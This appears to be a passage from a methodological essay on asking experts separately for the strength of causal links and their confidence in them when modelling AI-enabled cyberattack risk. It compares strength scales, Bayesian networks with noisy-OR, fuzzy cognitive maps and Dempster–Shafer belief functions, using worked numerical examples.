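# Asking experts separately for the strength of a causal link and their confidence in it, in judgements about AI risk

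## What strength and confidence mean for a causal link

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate how likely an AI system is to contribute to serious harm and how large the harm would be. They usually start from a risk pathway, a sequence of causal links that runs from a hazard, such as a model's skill at finding flaws in software, to a harm, such as money lost to criminals. Each link is a claim that changing one factor changes the chance or size of the next. Few of these links have good data behind them, so analysts ask experts for numbers. They can ask only how strong a link is, or they can also ask, separately, how sure the expert is. Whether the second way gives better estimates depends on what "strength", "confidence" and "better" mean, and each word has several meanings.

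### Risk pathways and expert judgement

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the steps between hazard and harm, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers only scenario building. It draws pathways as flowcharts without numbers, and treats a model's capability as the hazard because the same capability can serve research or an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also estimates risk. In its cyberattack models, risk combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each necessary tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. An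 AI system can raise any of these, and the increase it causes is called its uplift.

Engineers in the nuclear industry have multiplied probabilities along pathways since the 1970s, but they work with components whose ways of failing they can list in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the ways general-purpose AI systems fail cannot be listed like this, and they find no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. There are also no verifiable data connecting a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test of its abilities) to how much it helps a real attacker, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports, but experts on biological attacks have much less evidence, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes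 their estimates as relying more on reasoning about attacks that have never happened.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgements from experts and combine them. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, about a decade after its first use. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback on the group's answers between rounds, while the organisers control how they interact. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the Delphi method to companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Murray and colleagues use a modified form called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which each expert makes a private estimate, discusses it with the others and then privately estimates again.

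Organisers often train the experts in calibration too. Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen.

### Three scales for strength

In an invented case, an attacker completes a given step of a cyberattack in 30% of attempts without AI assistance and in 50% with it. How strong is the link between assistance and success?

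The obvious answer is 20 percentage points, which is the difference:

P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Another answer is that assistance makes success about 1.67 times as likely. This is the ratio:

P(effect | cause) ÷ P(effect | no cause) = 0.50 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.67

The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure called causal power. For a generative cause, meaning one that makes the effect more likely, it is the difference divided by the room the cause had to act in:

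[P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)] ÷ [1 − P(effect | no cause)] = 0.20 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.29

In other words, about 29% of the attempts that would have failed without assistance succeed with it. This assumes that assistance works independently of other causes of success and never makes an attempt fail that would have succeeded without it.

On all three scales, the probabilities must describe what would happen if someone intervened to supply or withhold the cause. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, requires this because a comparison of observed frequencies also reflects other influences. If skilled attackers use AI more than unskilled ones, AI users will succeed more often than non-users even where the AI contributes nothing.

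The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Here is the attack step beside two other invented links:

| Link | Chance of effect without and with the cause | Difference | Ratio | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare step | 1% → 5% | 0.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| Attack step | 30% → 50% | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.29 |
| Easy step | 90% → 99% | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The attack step is the strongest link by difference, the rare step by ratio, and the easy step by causal power. An expert who rates links from "weak" to "strong" without a named scale could defend any of these rankings.

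Measures of strength can also disagree in real data. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, describe trials of drugs that lower blood pressure. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a mild risk (about 15 in 1,000 over five years) and in patients with a moderate one (about 200 in 1,000). But the risk difference was 0.006 in the first group and 0.080 in the second, so a doctor would have to treat 167 patients to prevent one stroke in the first group and 13 in the second. Colnet and colleagues also cite two studies from 1992 in which physicians' readiness to treat depended on the scale that the researchers used to present the effect. Two causes can also produce the same difference but have different causal power. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, imagine a chemical that raises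 the share of mice expressing a gene from 50% to 60%, and another that raises it from 90% to 100%. The difference is 0.1 for both, but causal power is 0.2 for the first chemical and 1 for the second.

Sprenger argues for the difference as the default scale, partly because of how it behaves along a chain. When a cause reaches its effect through a single intermediate step, multiplying the differences for the two links gives the overall difference. Suppose the attack needs one further step, which the attacker can attempt only after completing the first. This further step succeeds 10% of the time, with or without AI. Assistance then raises the chance of completing both steps from 3% to 5%. The overall difference is 0.02, which is 0.20 times 0.10, and the ratio stays at 1.67.

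Sprenger counts this constancy against the ratio. Rain in New York raises umbrella sales, and on the ratio scale it is as strong a cause of "umbrella sales rise and Barcelona win their next match" as it is of the rise in sales alone, which he finds absurd. But the same property is convenient for an analyst who multiplies probabilities along a pathway. If every step is necessary and assistance affects only one of them, making that step 1.67 times as likely makes the whole attack 1.67 times as likely. The difference between the probabilities is better for counting the extra attacks that succeed.

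The scale matters most when an analyst applies an expert's answer to a new setting. Suppose a more skilled attacker, who already succeeds 60% of the time, gets the same assistance. If the assistance still adds 20 points, success rises to 80%. If the ratio stays the same, success rises to 100%, and if causal power stays the same, it rises to about 71%. If the expert has said only that the link is "moderate", that answer doesn't help the analyst choose among these figures.

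### Four things people call confidence

Two experts now assess the attack step. Both accept the 30% baseline and give 50% as their best guess for success with assistance. Expert A puts the true figure between 45% and 55%, and expert B puts it between 20% and 80%. Each gives their range a 90% chance of containing the true figure. This percentage is the range's stated coverage, and readers need it to compare the two ranges. If asked to rate the link as weak, moderate or strong, both experts might well choose "moderate". That rating would not show that A expects a gain of 15 to 25 percentage points, while B allows for anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 50.

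A and B differ in precision, the narrowness of the range in which an expert places the link strength. A wide range should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more research can reduce. Touzet and colleagues attribute much of the epistemic uncertainty about AI to missing historical data, outside researchers' limited access to models, and development methods that leave even developers unable to explain much of what their systems do. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Even if everybody knew that assisted attempts succeed exactly half the time, nobody could say whether the next one would succeed. An expert who widens a range because single attempts turn out differently has mixed the two kinds of uncertainty, so it is better to ask for the average success rate over many attempts. In the models of Murray and colleagues, the experts' ranges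 represent epistemic uncertainty.

Existence confidence is the probability that the link exists. Griffiths and Tenenbaum treat it as a choice between two diagrams, one in which only background causes produce the effect and one in which an arrow also runs from the candidate cause to the effect. The difference and causal power both measure the strength of that arrow assuming it exists, and neither shows how many observations it is based on. Lu et al. (2008) also distinguish judgements of strength from judgements of existence.

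The strength of a causal link can differ greatly from the confidence that it exists. Griffiths and Tenenbaum quote a figure of about 0.00083 for the difference that smoking makes to the chance of lung cancer, though no one seriously doubts that link. They also describe James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon who doused seven fever patients with cold water during an outbreak. All seven recovered, while two of the nine other people who fell ill died. On those figures, the causal power of cold water to bring about recovery is 1, the highest possible value, even though only seven patients received the treatment.

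Existence confidence also differs from precision about strength. Suppose an expert knows from earlier tests that a certain tool adds between 38 and 42 points to an attacker's success rate wherever defenders have not blocked it, but thinks there is a 50% chance that they have blocked it everywhere. She is precise about the strength of the link but quite unsure that it exists. Her average expectation is a gain of 20 points, the same as A's and B's, although she thinks the actual gain will be either zero or about 40. Conversely, an expert who has watched every group of testers improve with AI, some by 5 points and some by 50, can be sure that the link exists but unsure of its size.

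An evidence rating is a judgement of how good, plentiful and consistent the evidence about a link is. A high rating can accompany low existence confidence, because strong evidence can count against a link. If twenty well-run trials all find that assistance makes no difference, an expert should rate the evidence highly but have very little confidence that the link exists. A narrow range doesn't imply good evidence either. Expert A may have arrived at 45% to 55% after a single afternoon's demonstration.

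Self-confidence is how sure an expert is of his or her own answer. It depends on the person as much as on the link. A newcomer who has read those twenty trials may doubt that she understood them, and a veteran may feel certain because of an analogy with an older technology. Expert B could also have high self-confidence, if B is convinced that nobody can honestly give a range narrower than 20% to 80%. On a form that asks only "How confident are you, from 1 to 5?", B might enter a 5 for that conviction or a 1 for the width of the range, and an analyst could not tell which B had meant. Laboratory studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Griffiths and Tenenbaum note that some experiments ask people to rate how strong a causal relationship is, while others ask how probable it is or how confident they are that it exists. They also note that in 2005 psychologists were still working out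 how the wording affects the answers.

### What a better estimate could mean

The claim that separate questions improve estimates can mean at least four things. The simplest is that experts' best guesses become more accurate. This could plausibly happen because an expert who believes the figure is 50% but has doubts may lower the answer to 40% when there is only one box to fill in. With a second box for confidence, the expert could record the doubt there and leave the estimate at 50%. It would take experiments to find out whether experts actually do this.

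A second meaning is calibration. Experts' 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten, and asking about strength and confidence separately might bring experts closer to that rate. Calibration alone is not enough, since an expert can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful.

Separate answers might also help analysts revise estimates better when new evidence arrives. If a new trial finds that assisted attackers succeed 70% of the time, an analyst who takes the two ranges at face value should move B's estimate a long way and A's only a little. An analyst who had only two ratings of "moderate" could not work out how far to move either estimate.

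Finally, the answers might lead to better decisions. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if assisted success exceeds 60%. A's answer makes that very unlikely, so the developer can go ahead. B's answer leaves a real chance of it, so paying for more tests before release may be sensible. Both experts still give 50% as their best guess, so the decision could improve without any gain in accuracy.

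## How risk models represent an uncertain link

A separate question about confidence is worth asking only if the model can represent the answer. Many models use one number per link. Others use a range, a probability that the link exists, or a measure of ignorance, and each of these calls for different questions. Experts A and B from the attack example illustrate the differences. Both think AI assistance raises an attacker's success from 30% to 50%, but A's 90% range for assisted success is 45% to 55%, while B's is 20% to 80%.

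### Probability tables in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The variables that point to a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In the example, "AI assistance" points to "step succeeds". The analyst asks how often attackers succeed without assistance and how often with it. A and B both answer 30% and 50%, so their tables are identical.

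To preserve the difference between A and B, the analyst can replace the 50% entry with a probability distribution that matches each expert's range. Analysts commonly use the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose two parameters behave like counts of past successes and failures. A's range corresponds roughly to Beta(135, 135), as if A had watched 270 assisted attempts and half had succeeded. B's corresponds to about Beta(3.3, 3.3), as if B had watched fewer than seven attempts.

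For the next attempt, only the mean of the distribution matters, and it is 50% for both. The difference appears when results come in. Suppose testers run 20 assisted attempts and 14 succeed. The analyst adds the new successes and failures to each expert's counts:

A: (135 + 14) ÷ (270 + 20) ≈ 0.51

B: (3.3 + 14) ÷ (6.6 + 20) ≈ 0.65

The same test moves A's estimate by one point and B's by fifteen. This is an improvement only if the ranges reflect how much the experts actually know. If A was overconfident, the narrow range makes the analyst slow to correct A's mistake.

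The baseline question is easy to answer incorrectly. According to *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009), experts can say how likely a smoker is to get throat cancer, but when asked about non-smokers, most of them give the rate for everybody. In the attack example, if half of all attackers already use AI, the overall success rate is 40%. An expert who gives that figure for attackers without AI halves the apparent gain, from 20 percentage points to 10. Asking about confidence won't catch the error, because the expert may be rightly sure that 40% is the overall rate.

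The number of questions is also a problem. A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, which is 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* puts the practical limit at three or four parents, and *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) describes filling in the numbers as the most burdensome stage for experts. Asking for a best guess and both ends of a range triples the count, to 3,072 answers for ten parents.

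A shortcut called noisy-OR reduces this to one strength per cause. Each cause has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails to produce it. For two causes with strengths p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

Analysts usually add a base rate, or "leak", for the causes that the diagram leaves out. In the attack example the leak is 0.30. The strength of AI assistance is then about 0.29, the same as its causal power on Cheng's measure, and the formula gives the right answer, 1 − (0.70 × 0.71) ≈ 0.50. Suppose a stolen password is another cause, with a strength of 0.50. Without asking any expert about the combination, the analyst can calculate that an attacker with both the password and the assistance succeeds in 1 − (0.70 × 0.71 × 0.50) ≈ 75% of attempts.

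Noisy-OR needs M + 1 numbers for M causes and a leak, according to the University of Washington's *NOISY-OR* course notes. Ten causes therefore need 11 numbers, or 33 if the expert gives a best guess, a lower bound and an upper bound for each. An expert might answer 33 questions in an afternoon, so noisy-OR can make it practical to ask about confidence.

The wording of the question has to match the formula, though. If the analyst asks how often attackers succeed when AI assistance is the only listed cause present, the expert's answer of 50% already includes the leak. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020) gives the correction for a medical network, where the chance that a disease stays absent when one risk factor is present equals the leak's term multiplied by the risk factor's own term. Here, dividing the 0.50 chance of failure by the leak's term of 0.70 gives 0.71 as the term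 for AI assistance, so its strength is 0.29. An analyst who enters 0.50 as the strength gets a success rate of 65% instead of the expert's 50%.

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), a reissue of a 1987 conference paper by Max Henrion, describes a network for diagnosing apple trees. In it, late pruning, late fertiliser and a warm autumn could each make a tree grow late in the season. Henrion obtained probabilities for all eight combinations of these causes, then found that the noisy-OR shortcut with a base rate gave nearly the same distribution. For another variable in the network, an extended version of noisy-OR cut the numbers needed from 54 to 10.

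That result depends on causes that act independently, without strengthening each other. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* reports that causes seldom behave this way in the networks its method was built for, some of which were for defence. Causes may also strengthen each other in cyberattacks. A novice may need AI to make any use of a stolen password, in which case the password and AI together would achieve more than noisy-OR predicts. The paper's alternative to noisy-OR asks experts for the relative weight of each parent and for probabilities at a limited set of combinations, and the number of questions still grows only in proportion to the number of parents. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* notes that many authors recommend noisy-OR because it saves effort, but that there is little evidence on how it affects a network's performance.

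### A separate chance that the link exists

A Beta distribution can show that B is unsure how large the gain is, but it can't show that B thinks there may be no gain, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any exact value. To capture existence confidence, the analyst has to ask both how likely assistance is to make a real difference to this step and how large the difference would be if it did.

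The model then treats the link as a mixture. With probability q the link exists and its strength follows the expert's distribution. Otherwise its strength is zero. Two formulas summarise the result:

mean gain = q × (mean strength if the link exists)

variance = q × (variance of strength if it exists) + q(1 − q) × (mean strength if it exists)²

The earlier expert, here called C, sees a 50% chance that defenders have blocked a tool that would otherwise add 38 to 42 points. Her mean gain is 20 points, the same as B's, and her standard deviation is about 20 points, close to B's 18. An analyst who kept only the mean and standard deviation could barely tell B and C apart.

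B and C disagree about the chances of both moderate and large gains. B's Beta distribution gives about a 38% chance of a gain between 10 and 30 points, which C thinks is practically impossible. C gives a 50% chance of a gain above 35 points, while B gives only about 22%. An analyst who stored C's view as one wide range would treat moderate gains as the most likely outcome.

B and C also learn differently from the same test. Suppose attackers use the tool in 20 attempts and succeed in 14. Attackers succeed about 70% of the time if the tool works and 30% if defenders have blocked it, so this result is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁸, or about 880, times as probable if the tool works as if it is blocked. C's confidence that the link exists therefore jumps from 50% to 99.9%. Her estimate of the success rate with the tool goes to 70%, while B's goes to 65%. Checking whether defenders have blocked the tool would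 be easier than running 20 attacks and would settle most of C's uncertainty, but there is no similar check for B.

An expert who gives only an average gain leaves all this out. An average gain of 20 points could mean a certain gain of 20, an 80% chance of 25 or a 40% chance of 50. B's range is also ambiguous, because B may be sure that assistance helps but unsure how much, or may give it a 60% chance of helping by about 33 points. Asking A the extra question would probably change little, since A's whole range lies well above the baseline.

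Asking separately can also introduce an error that a single question avoids. If C lowers her strength estimate from 40 points to 20 because of her doubts, and the analyst then multiplies it by 0.5, her doubts are counted twice and the model gives a gain of 10 points instead of 20. The analyst must therefore ask for the strength on the assumption that the link exists. The question about whether the link exists needs a minimum effect size, such as one percentage point. Otherwise, nearly every expert could answer 100%, because assistance is bound to change the success rate by some tiny amount.

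### Weights in fuzzy cognitive maps

Bayesian networks can't contain loops, but many social processes do. For example, successful attacks may attract more attackers, who in turn develop better tools. Fuzzy cognitive maps, introduced by the engineer Bart Kosko in 1986, allow loops. Each concept has a level, usually from 0 to 1, and each arrow has a weight from −1 (strongly decreases) to 1 (strongly increases). "Fuzzy" means a matter of degree. In *Beyond DAGs*, Osoba and Kosko (2019) distinguish a fuzzy value, which describes how far something happens, from a probability, which describes whether it happens.

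Such a map produces a pattern without a probability. Osoba and Kosko built one from a political scientist's account of rivalry between the United States and China, and nearly 80% of the starting scenarios led to warlike conflict. They counted every scenario as equally likely, so that percentage isn't the probability of war.

An ordinary map uses one number to show both whether a causal link exists and how strong it is. *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes* (Panda and Kosko, 2025) defines a weight of zero as no causal relationship, and a weight near zero means a weak one. An expert who suspects a strong link but isn't sure of it can't record that. The problem gets worse when analysts merge several experts' maps by taking a weighted average, because an expert who left a concept out is treated as having given all its links a weight of zero. In one of the paper's worked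 examples, only one of three experts includes both of two particular concepts, and that expert gives the link between them a weight of 1. This expert counts for 30% of the average, so the merged weight is 0.3. The result would have been the same if all three experts had thought the link weak and given it a weight of 0.3.

Suppose a weight of 1 means a gain of 100 percentage points, and experts A and B both give 0.2 for how strongly assistance raises success. An extension called the fuzzy grey cognitive map replaces single weights with ranges, so A can give 0.15 to 0.25 and B −0.10 to 0.50. Some analysts then use the midpoint of each range, which is again 0.2 for both experts. Lavin and Giabbanelli (2017), in *Analyzing and Simplifying Model Uncertainty in Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, object that this defeats the purpose of collecting ranges.

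They run the map with the ends of the ranges instead. Each step adds a concept's current level to the weighted influences on it and passes the sum through a function (the hyperbolic tangent) that keeps levels between −1 and 1. In the attack example, with assistance held at 1 and success starting at 0.30, a weight of 0.2 makes success settle at 0.73. The ends of A's range give 0.68 and 0.77, and the ends of B's give −0.61 and 0.88, so the results still reflect B's doubt about whether assistance helps or hinders. But 0.73 isn't a success rate of 73%, and the 30% baseline has no effect on it, because the level settles there wherever it starts.

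Trying both ends of every range takes 2ᵏ runs for k links, or 256 for eight links. Lavin and Giabbanelli use these runs to find the ranges that hardly affect the output, and replace them with single numbers. On three published maps, they could simplify almost half of a model under common settings. An analyst could use the same method to decide which links need a careful question about precision.

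Ranges still leave out how far to trust the expert's answer. Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who founded fuzzy set theory, proposed Z-numbers to record this. A Z-number pairs a value with a judgement of how reliable that value is. Expert A might answer "moderate, very likely" and expert B "moderate, not very likely". The pair is useful only if analysts keep its two parts separate. If an analyst multiplies strength by reliability to get a single weight, a link of strength 0.2 with a reliability of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.05, the same as a link of strength 0.05 about which the expert is certain.

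In a doctoral thesis at Coventry University, *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with Type 2 Fuzzy Sets*, Al Farsi (2022) compared maps whose weights carry a kind of reliability with simpler ones. Three lecturers at a college in Oman built a map of how well a mathematics module performs, with four links connecting attendance, coursework marks, exam marks and overall performance. For each link, each lecturer marked a range on a scale and did so again four weeks later. A value within a weight counts for more if several lecturers' ranges include it, and if a lecturer included it both times. The reliability therefore comes from agreement rather than from anything the lecturers said about their own confidence, and the weights aren't Z-numbers.

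Al Farsi then scored 30 modules in three ways and correlated the scores with the lecturers' ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the richer map, 0.08 for a map with simpler weights, and 0.28 for the college's existing traffic-light system, which uses pass rates and the spread of marks.

These figures are weak evidence for putting reliability into the weights. With 30 modules, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about −0.02 to 0.62, which includes both zero and the traffic-light result. The two maps also differed in more than their weights. The simpler one used a standard repeated calculation, and its scores for all 30 modules fell between 0.857 and 0.864, leaving hardly any variation to correlate with anything. This is probably because the calculation settles at about the same level whatever marks go in, which also removed the baseline from the attack example. The richer map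 used a new calculation that avoids this problem, and may have done better for that reason alone.

The thesis also reports a 5.46% improvement in accuracy over a conventional map in diagnosing autism. But Al Farsi reduced each weight to a single number before running the map, so the calculation did not have reliability as an input. Any benefit must have come from how the weights were first obtained.

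Another test raises doubts about whether the richer map keeps strength and precision separate. In *A Non-Iterative Reasoning Algorithm for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Al Farsi, Petrovic and Doctor widened the lecturers' ranges for the link from coursework to performance without moving the centres. Moving each end by only 0.01 raised one module's score from 0.29 to 0.61. They regard this sensitivity as a sign that uncertainty passes through the map, but a slightly less precise expert judgement with the same central estimate should make the result slightly less certain rather than double it.

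The benchmark is limited because there was no independent measure of how well the modules had performed, and the three lecturers who rated them had also built the map. Agreement with their ratings can show that a map imitates their judgement, which was Al Farsi and colleagues' stated aim, but not that their judgement is right. If all three lecturers overrate the importance of exam marks, a map that does the same will agree with them better than one that doesn't. Correlation also ignores differences in level. For example, the richer map gave one module 0.11, while the lecturers gave it 0.62.

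### Belief functions and ignorance

Belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, let an expert reserve part of an answer for ignorance. Lohn (2026) recommends them for AI risk in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He thinks ignorance is a larger source of uncertainty about AI risk than chance is.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability for a star on the next roll. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence for a star supports a figure of 1/6, which the theory calls Belief. Only two sides definitely lack a star, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which is called Plausibility. Lohn writes the assessment as a triplet of certainty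 for the claim, certainty against it, and ignorance: [C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

To fill in a triplet, Lohn proposes that policymakers ask for a probability, as they do now, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are about a claim that is either true or false, so they don't measure the strength of a link directly. The analyst first has to turn strength into a claim, such as "assisted success exceeds 60%", where 60% is the level at which the developer in the earlier example had promised extra safeguards.

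The experts' ranges are enough to fill in triplets for this claim. A puts 90% on values between 45% and 55%, which all count against the claim. The other 10% lies outside that range and could fall on either side of 60%, so A's triplet is [0, 0.9, 0.1]. B puts 90% on values between 20% and 80%, which could also fall on either side of 60%. The same is true of the 10% outside B's range, so B's triplet is [0, 0, 1], which represents complete ignorance. Belief is 0 for both experts, while Plausibility is 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

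The Beta distributions give the same claim a probability of under 0.1% for A and about 31% for B. Much of that 31% depends on the shape of the curve, which the analyst chose. The curve treats values near 50% as more likely than values near 80%, although B never said they were. The belief function doesn't add this assumption, but its answer of "anywhere from 0 to 1" is little help to the developer in deciding whether to pay for safeguards.

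Combining experts requires a rule for handling conflict. Lohn works through two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Where both experts support catastrophe, or one supports it and the other is ignorant, the product counts as support:

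(0.15 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.32

If each expert assigns the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The experts' agreement on catastrophe is now 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the other two values by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

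| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two opening answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore give a combined Belief of 3% or 32%. This is a good reason to ask experts what the rest of their answer means, since the analyst has no other way to know.

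Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers about AI. For experts interpreting shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. He applies it to the same experts after assuming that each is only 30% reliable, which lowers their certainty of catastrophe to 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling gives 0.052, while Dempster's rule gives 0.078, higher than either expert's figure, because it counts each expert as independent evidence.

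The weakest part of the brief is its conversion of triplets into probabilities. Lohn uses p = C ÷ (C + N), which ignores I altogether. This works for the die, where (1/6) ÷ (3/6) = 1/3, if the hidden sides are likely to resemble the visible ones. The obvious alternative is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. The two methods can give very different answers:

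| Triplet [C, N, I] | C ÷ (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 |

An expert with the middle triplet knows almost nothing, but Lohn's formula turns a tiny imbalance in the evidence into a confident-looking 25%. The result is worse in the last row, where an expert with modest evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and much ignorance comes out as certain that it will happen. For B's triplet of [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

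Lohn adds that ignorance works like a uniform prior of 0.5. That fits his formula if C and N are relative likelihoods that update an even starting chance, but then only their ratio matters, so 0.001 against 0.003 has the same effect as 0.25 against 0.75, whatever the amount of ignorance. The choice of formula affects one of the brief's main arguments. Lohn shows that sceptical and concerned forecasters whose probabilities of AI-caused extinction differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. If the analyst instead splits ignorance evenly between C and N, those triplets give probabilities of about 25% and 50%, which differ by a factor of two.

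Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, argued in 1990 that belief functions measure how far the evidence proves a claim rather than how likely the claim is to be true. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, so Belief in the suspect's guilt is 0.8. The probability of guilt is higher, as Lohn notes, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Pearl also found that common ways of writing if-then statements as belief functions give counterintuitive results when the statements are chained together. This is a serious problem for risk pathways, which are chains of such statements.

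Zadeh objected to Dempster's rule. In his best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each leaves a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so when Dempster's rule removes the conflict, the combined Belief in a tumour is 100%. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, but that gives the doctors almost nothing to act on.

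Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results and that no single rule suits every case. He concedes that triplets may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities. But he thinks triplets could be more accurate where an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claim. His main reply is that "accuracy is not the primary reason to move away from probability". His aim is to help people think and communicate about risk, and he cites Pearl's own remark that belief functions suit the way people summarise observations.

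That defence of the questions is reasonable, because a policymaker can see from A's [0, 0.9, 0.1] and B's [0, 0, 1] how far the two experts differ, and nobody has to convert or combine the triplets first. An experiment could measure whether readers understand triplets better than a probability with a range, but Lohn doesn't report one.

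## When a confidence rating changes the result

Including an expert's range in a model doesn't always change the result. Experts A and B both put the chance of assisted success at 50%, and the difference in their ranges had no effect on the result for the next attempt. Over a whole pathway, the width of the ranges may again make no difference, or it may change the result fifty-fold. That depends on whether an expert who is wrong about one link is likely to be wrong about the others too, and on what the analyst wants to find out.

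### Independent links

Suppose an attack needs n steps in a row, and each step has its own probability of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. An expert is unsure of all these probabilities, but learning one of them would tell the expert nothing about the rest. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then:

P(all steps succeed) = E[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ]

= E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[pₙ]

E is the average over everything the expert considers possible. The second line follows from the first because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The result depends only on those averages, so two steps at 50% each give 25%, whether A or B supplied the numbers.

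This holds however wide the ranges are. An expert might think that each of two steps succeeds either 10% or 90% of the time, with both figures equally likely. The mean for each step is 50%. The chance of completing both steps is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal odds, and these average 25%. An expert who is certain that each step succeeds half the time also gets 25%. The two differ only in the spread around that average, since the first expert thinks the true figure is probably below 10% but could be 81%.

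An analyst who needs only the expected number of successful attacks, and whose links really are independent, can therefore skip the questions about precision.

The result applies to means, though, and an expert's "best guess" may not be a mean. Suppose two new experts, D and E, both expect each of five steps to succeed 10% of the time on average. D's view follows Beta(1, 9), equivalent to one success in ten attempts, and E's follows Beta(10, 90), equivalent to ten in a hundred. D's 90% range runs from 0.6% to 28%, and E's from about 6% to 15%. If the links are independent, both experts' means give the five-step attack a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But D's distribution is lopsided, with a median of only 7.4%. If D gives that median as a best guess, the analyst gets about 0.000002, which is too low by a factor of more than four. Asking for a range, or for the average success rate in plain terms,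 would reveal the problem.

### Links that share an unknown

Now suppose the five steps all have the same unknown probability of success, because they all depend on how well an AI model works without human help. If the true figure is 2%, it is 2% at every step, and if it is 25%, it is 25% at every step. The analyst has to average p⁵ over the expert's distribution, which gives:

D: 1/10 × 2/11 × 3/12 × 4/13 × 5/14 ≈ 0.0005

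E: 10/100 × 11/101 × 12/102 × 13/103 × 14/104 ≈ 0.00002

D's answer is fifty times the figure for independent links and E's is about twice that figure, even though both experts give 10% for any single step.

D starts with one success in ten attempts. If the first step succeeds, that is evidence that the steps are easier than D thought, so the count becomes two in eleven. If the next three steps also succeed, D's estimate for the fifth is five in fourteen, or 36%. E's estimate for the fifth step is only 13%, because E starts with much more experience and each success changes the estimate less.

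For two links, a single formula covers both the independent and the shared case:

E[p₁ × p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + r × s₁ × s₂

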